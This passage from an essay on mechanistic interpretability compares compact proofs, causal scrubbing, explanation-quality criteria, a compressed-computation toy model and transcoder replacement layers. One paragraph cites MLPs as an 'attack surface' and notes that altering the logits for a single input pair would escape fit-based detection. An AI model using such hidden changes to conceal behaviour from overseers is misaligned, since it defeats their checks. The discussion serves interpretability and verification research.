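The logit fit also doesn't measure how well an account explains the mechanism. The pizza formula follows from the integral, which explains how the ReLU layer produces the main part of the logits. The clock formula fits the logits better but has no such explanation behind it.

The last two rows measure the same quantity, the first by trying every sum and the second by a short worst-case calculation. An account can therefore describe the weights almost perfectly and still give a poor bound, if nobody can show without a lot of computation that the remaining errors cancel.

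### Does a long proof show missing understanding?

Yip and colleagues treat the computation needed to check an MLP's behaviour as a measure of understanding, where less computation means a better explanation. Gross's experience supports this. He told Filan that every time he got stuck while compressing a proof about modular addition, he looked closer and found that he didn't understand that part of the network. He gave the loose bound on the integral as an example.

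The unexplained part also matters in practice. Yip and colleagues describe MLPs as a large "attack surface" because such flexible layers leave many ways to change a model's behaviour. An explanation that treats the MLP as a black box leaves many free parameters, which makes unusual behaviour harder to detect. In the example above, changing the logits for only one pair of numbers would lower the variance explained by about five parts in a million, which is too little to notice in a measurement of fit.

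A valid proof can't certify an accuracy above the true one, so it could never certify such a network as perfect. But to distinguish it from a perfect network, the bound would have to be within 0.03 percentage points of 100%, because a looser bound is consistent with both. The argument about hidden behaviour supports aiming for tight proofs, but the existing bounds on the ReLU layer are far too loose to rule such behaviour out.

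Gross compared the problem to explaining how a person grows. A full account would have to cover the growth processes and show that nothing in the body acts like a poison, even one that kills in tiny doses. He said interpretability researchers mostly explain the behaviour that occurs and spend little time on why other behaviour doesn't.

One objection is that worst-case bounds penalise harmless noise, as they did in the Max-of-K models. Gross's preliminary tests suggest that such cases are uncommon, but the objection still holds where they occur.

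A related objection is that some true facts, such as random vectors being nearly perpendicular, may have no short proof. It helps to separate, as Gross does, explaining an algorithm from showing that a network's weights implement it. Someone could understand the algorithm completely and still need a long proof that the weights implement it. A long proof is therefore better evidence that we don't understand the weights than that we don't understand the algorithm.

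A short proof can also teach us very little, and the cubic proof for Max-of-K needed hardly any insight into the network. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, though they did learn some smaller things. For example, replacing each row of the table for the direct path with the average row hardly changed the bound, which shows that this path depends little on the final token.

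Gross expects that the easiest way to make a proof about a language model more compact would be to merge cases such as two capitalisations of the same word. If the model treats both alike, the proof can merge them without explaining how the model processes either one.

Such a merger saves little computation, so it arguably should score low on this measure. This argument holds for capitalisation but not for the cubic proof, which saved an enormous amount of computation. Proof length seems to measure how many inputs an insight lets us treat together, which can differ from how much we learn about the mechanism.

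Gross told Filan that, judged strictly by compact proofs, "the mech interp that everyone's doing is horrible." He added that this judgment concerns guarantees, and that the field is doing reasonably well at finding meaningful structure.

### Causal scrubbing

The main empirical alternative is causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed in 2022. An explanation of a network implies that some differences between inputs don't matter to a given component. The researcher replaces the component's output with the output it gives on another input that differs only in those ways, and randomises the parts the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the explanation is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

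Under the clock formula, for example, the logits depend only on the sum of the two numbers. If the modular addition network were run on 3 and 4 but with the MLP output it computed for 1 and 6, the answer should therefore still be 7. It almost certainly would be, because the MLP output supplies nearly all of the logits.

The explanation passes the test, but it would also pass for a network that had memorised every answer. The test confirms that the output contains the sum, but doesn't show how the neurons compute it. The test would be stricter for an explanation that specified what each neuron contributes.

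Gross similarly objected that the whole network, offered as an explanation of itself, passes causal scrubbing perfectly. Penalising explanations with many parts doesn't solve this, because someone could put the entire computation into a single part. Filan suggested measuring the length of the description in bits instead. Gross replied that a network that finds the maximum perfectly could be described as "it computes max", which is short and accurate but doesn't explain how this network does it. Measuring proof length avoids the problem because a proof has to establish that these particular weights compute the maximum.

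Filan also pointed out that researchers had already used causal scrubbing to find that some explanations held up less well than they had thought, so a test can be useful even if it can be cheated.

Compact proofs and causal scrubbing are closer than these objections suggest. Gross said that a probabilistic version of compact proofs would look a lot like causal scrubbing, but would also count the computation needed to run the explanation and check that it matches the network. He considers causal scrubbing a good measure of an explanation's faithfulness and proof length a good measure of its depth.

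Causal scrubbing is also much easier to apply to a large model because it needs only samples, but this means it can miss rare failures.

### Other qualities of a good explanation

*Evaluating Explanations* compares interpretability methods against more than a dozen qualities that philosophers of science value in a theory. Two are essential: an explanation must make testable predictions, and it must trace a causal chain from input to output. Among explanations that meet these requirements, the framework gives the most importance to simplicity, success on new observations, and being hard to vary. The last of these means that an explanation E is at a local maximum of

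log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data, and k(E) measures E's complexity. If an explanation is hard to vary, adding an exception costs more in complexity than it gains in accuracy, and removing a part loses more accuracy than the simplification is worth.

The framework finds gaps in the common methods:

- Sorting inputs or activations into clusters simplifies a model's behaviour but doesn't trace its causes.
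- Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few learned features, can be easy to vary because researchers can keep adding features.
- Circuit analysis identifies the components responsible for a behaviour, but it usually treats each behaviour separately.

Compact proofs instead measure the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that other methods produce. Both criteria are necessary. A brute-force proof, for example, is accurate, testable and causal, but it simplifies nothing because it treats every input separately.

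*Evaluating Explanations* concludes that compact proofs are a promising approach because they take many of these qualities into account. The ratings are its two authors' judgments, and one of them, Jaburi, also worked on the proofs for permutation networks. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

A bound on one network's accuracy doesn't test whether an explanation predicts anything new. The account of the permutation networks correctly ranks representations by how often networks learn them. That ranking is some of the best evidence for the account, and it came from outside the proofs.

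*Evaluating Explanations* also lists the choice of simplicity measure as an open question. Besides computation, simplicity could be measured by the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently.

### A layer that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons

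Good performance can suggest the wrong mechanism even in a very small MLP. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model of what they called compressed computation, in which an MLP with 50 ReLU neurons seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions. The inputs x₁ to x₁₀₀ lay between −1 and 1, and most were zero. For each input, the network had to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ). A path around the MLP supplied xᵢ, so the MLP only had to compute ReLU(xᵢ).

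With 50 neurons, the obvious solution is to compute half of the functions exactly and output zero for the rest, which gives a mean squared error of 0.083 per active input. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs alike, so it appeared to be computing several functions with the same neurons.

The path around the MLP turned out to be responsible. It passed the inputs through a fixed random matrix and back, which mixed a small amount of every input into every output. The MLP therefore had to produce

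ReLU(x) + Mx

where the mixing matrix M corrects for this unwanted mixing. Later experiments varied M directly. With M set to zero, the trained layer did no better than the obvious solution. As M grew from zero, the error at first fell almost in a straight line, and then rose again when M became large. When the researchers took a layer trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the error immediately jumped to 0.083 or above.

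Nobody has fully reverse-engineered the trained layer, but a rough calculation shows how mixing can help. It assumes that only one input is active and that the neurons' input weights are never negative, as is mostly true in the trained layer. The layer then acts as a single matrix on positive inputs, and ideally that matrix would be the identity plus M. With 50 neurons, the layer can cover only 50 of the 100 directions.

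Without mixing, all directions matter equally, so the layer misses half of the target. A symmetric M makes some directions more important than others, and the layer can cover the 50 that matter most. With mixing of about the original strength, the error could fall to roughly 0.064, even counting negative inputs, for which the layer outputs zero. That would account for most of the improvement from 0.083 to 0.06.

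A proof that the error is low would not have exposed the mistake, because the error was low. The useful test was to remove the mixing and check whether the apparent skill survived. Trying to derive the low error from the supposed mechanism might also have exposed the mistake, since the derivation could not have used M.

### Replacement layers in language models

Researchers often study a language model's MLP by training a transcoder to replace it. A transcoder is a wider layer that predicts the MLP's output from its input, with only a few of its neurons, called features, active at a time. Gross told Filan that such a replacement can shorten a proof even when it makes the network larger, because there is less to compute for each input.

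*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can each contribute to the output of several layers. Even with the largest set of transcoders, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of a varied set of prompts.

This doesn't mean that the transcoders explain half of what the MLPs do. Small errors in early layers can grow in later ones and change the answer, so the figure could understate how well the transcoders capture individual layers. But two models can also predict the same token for different reasons, especially when the token is easy to guess.

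To study a particular prompt, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues add back the transcoders' errors at each layer, so that the output exactly matches the original model's. The added values come from running the original model and are unexplained, much like the entries in a brute-force proof.

The 50% figure is an average over sampled prompts, so it doesn't bound the error on any other prompt. Measuring the error on a new prompt requires running the original MLP, which is the computation a compact proof is supposed to avoid. A proof would instead have to bound the difference between the MLP and its replacement over many inputs at once, which again requires reasoning about nonlinear layers.

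A proof also needs more than a list of connections between features. As Gross understands it, much of the work on circuits of sparse autoencoder features identifies which features influence which others but doesn't specify how to calculate one from another. He also objected that many explanations cover only a narrow behaviour on a small set of inputs. Running the model on those inputs takes about as much computation as running the explanation, so the explanation hardly shortens the proof.
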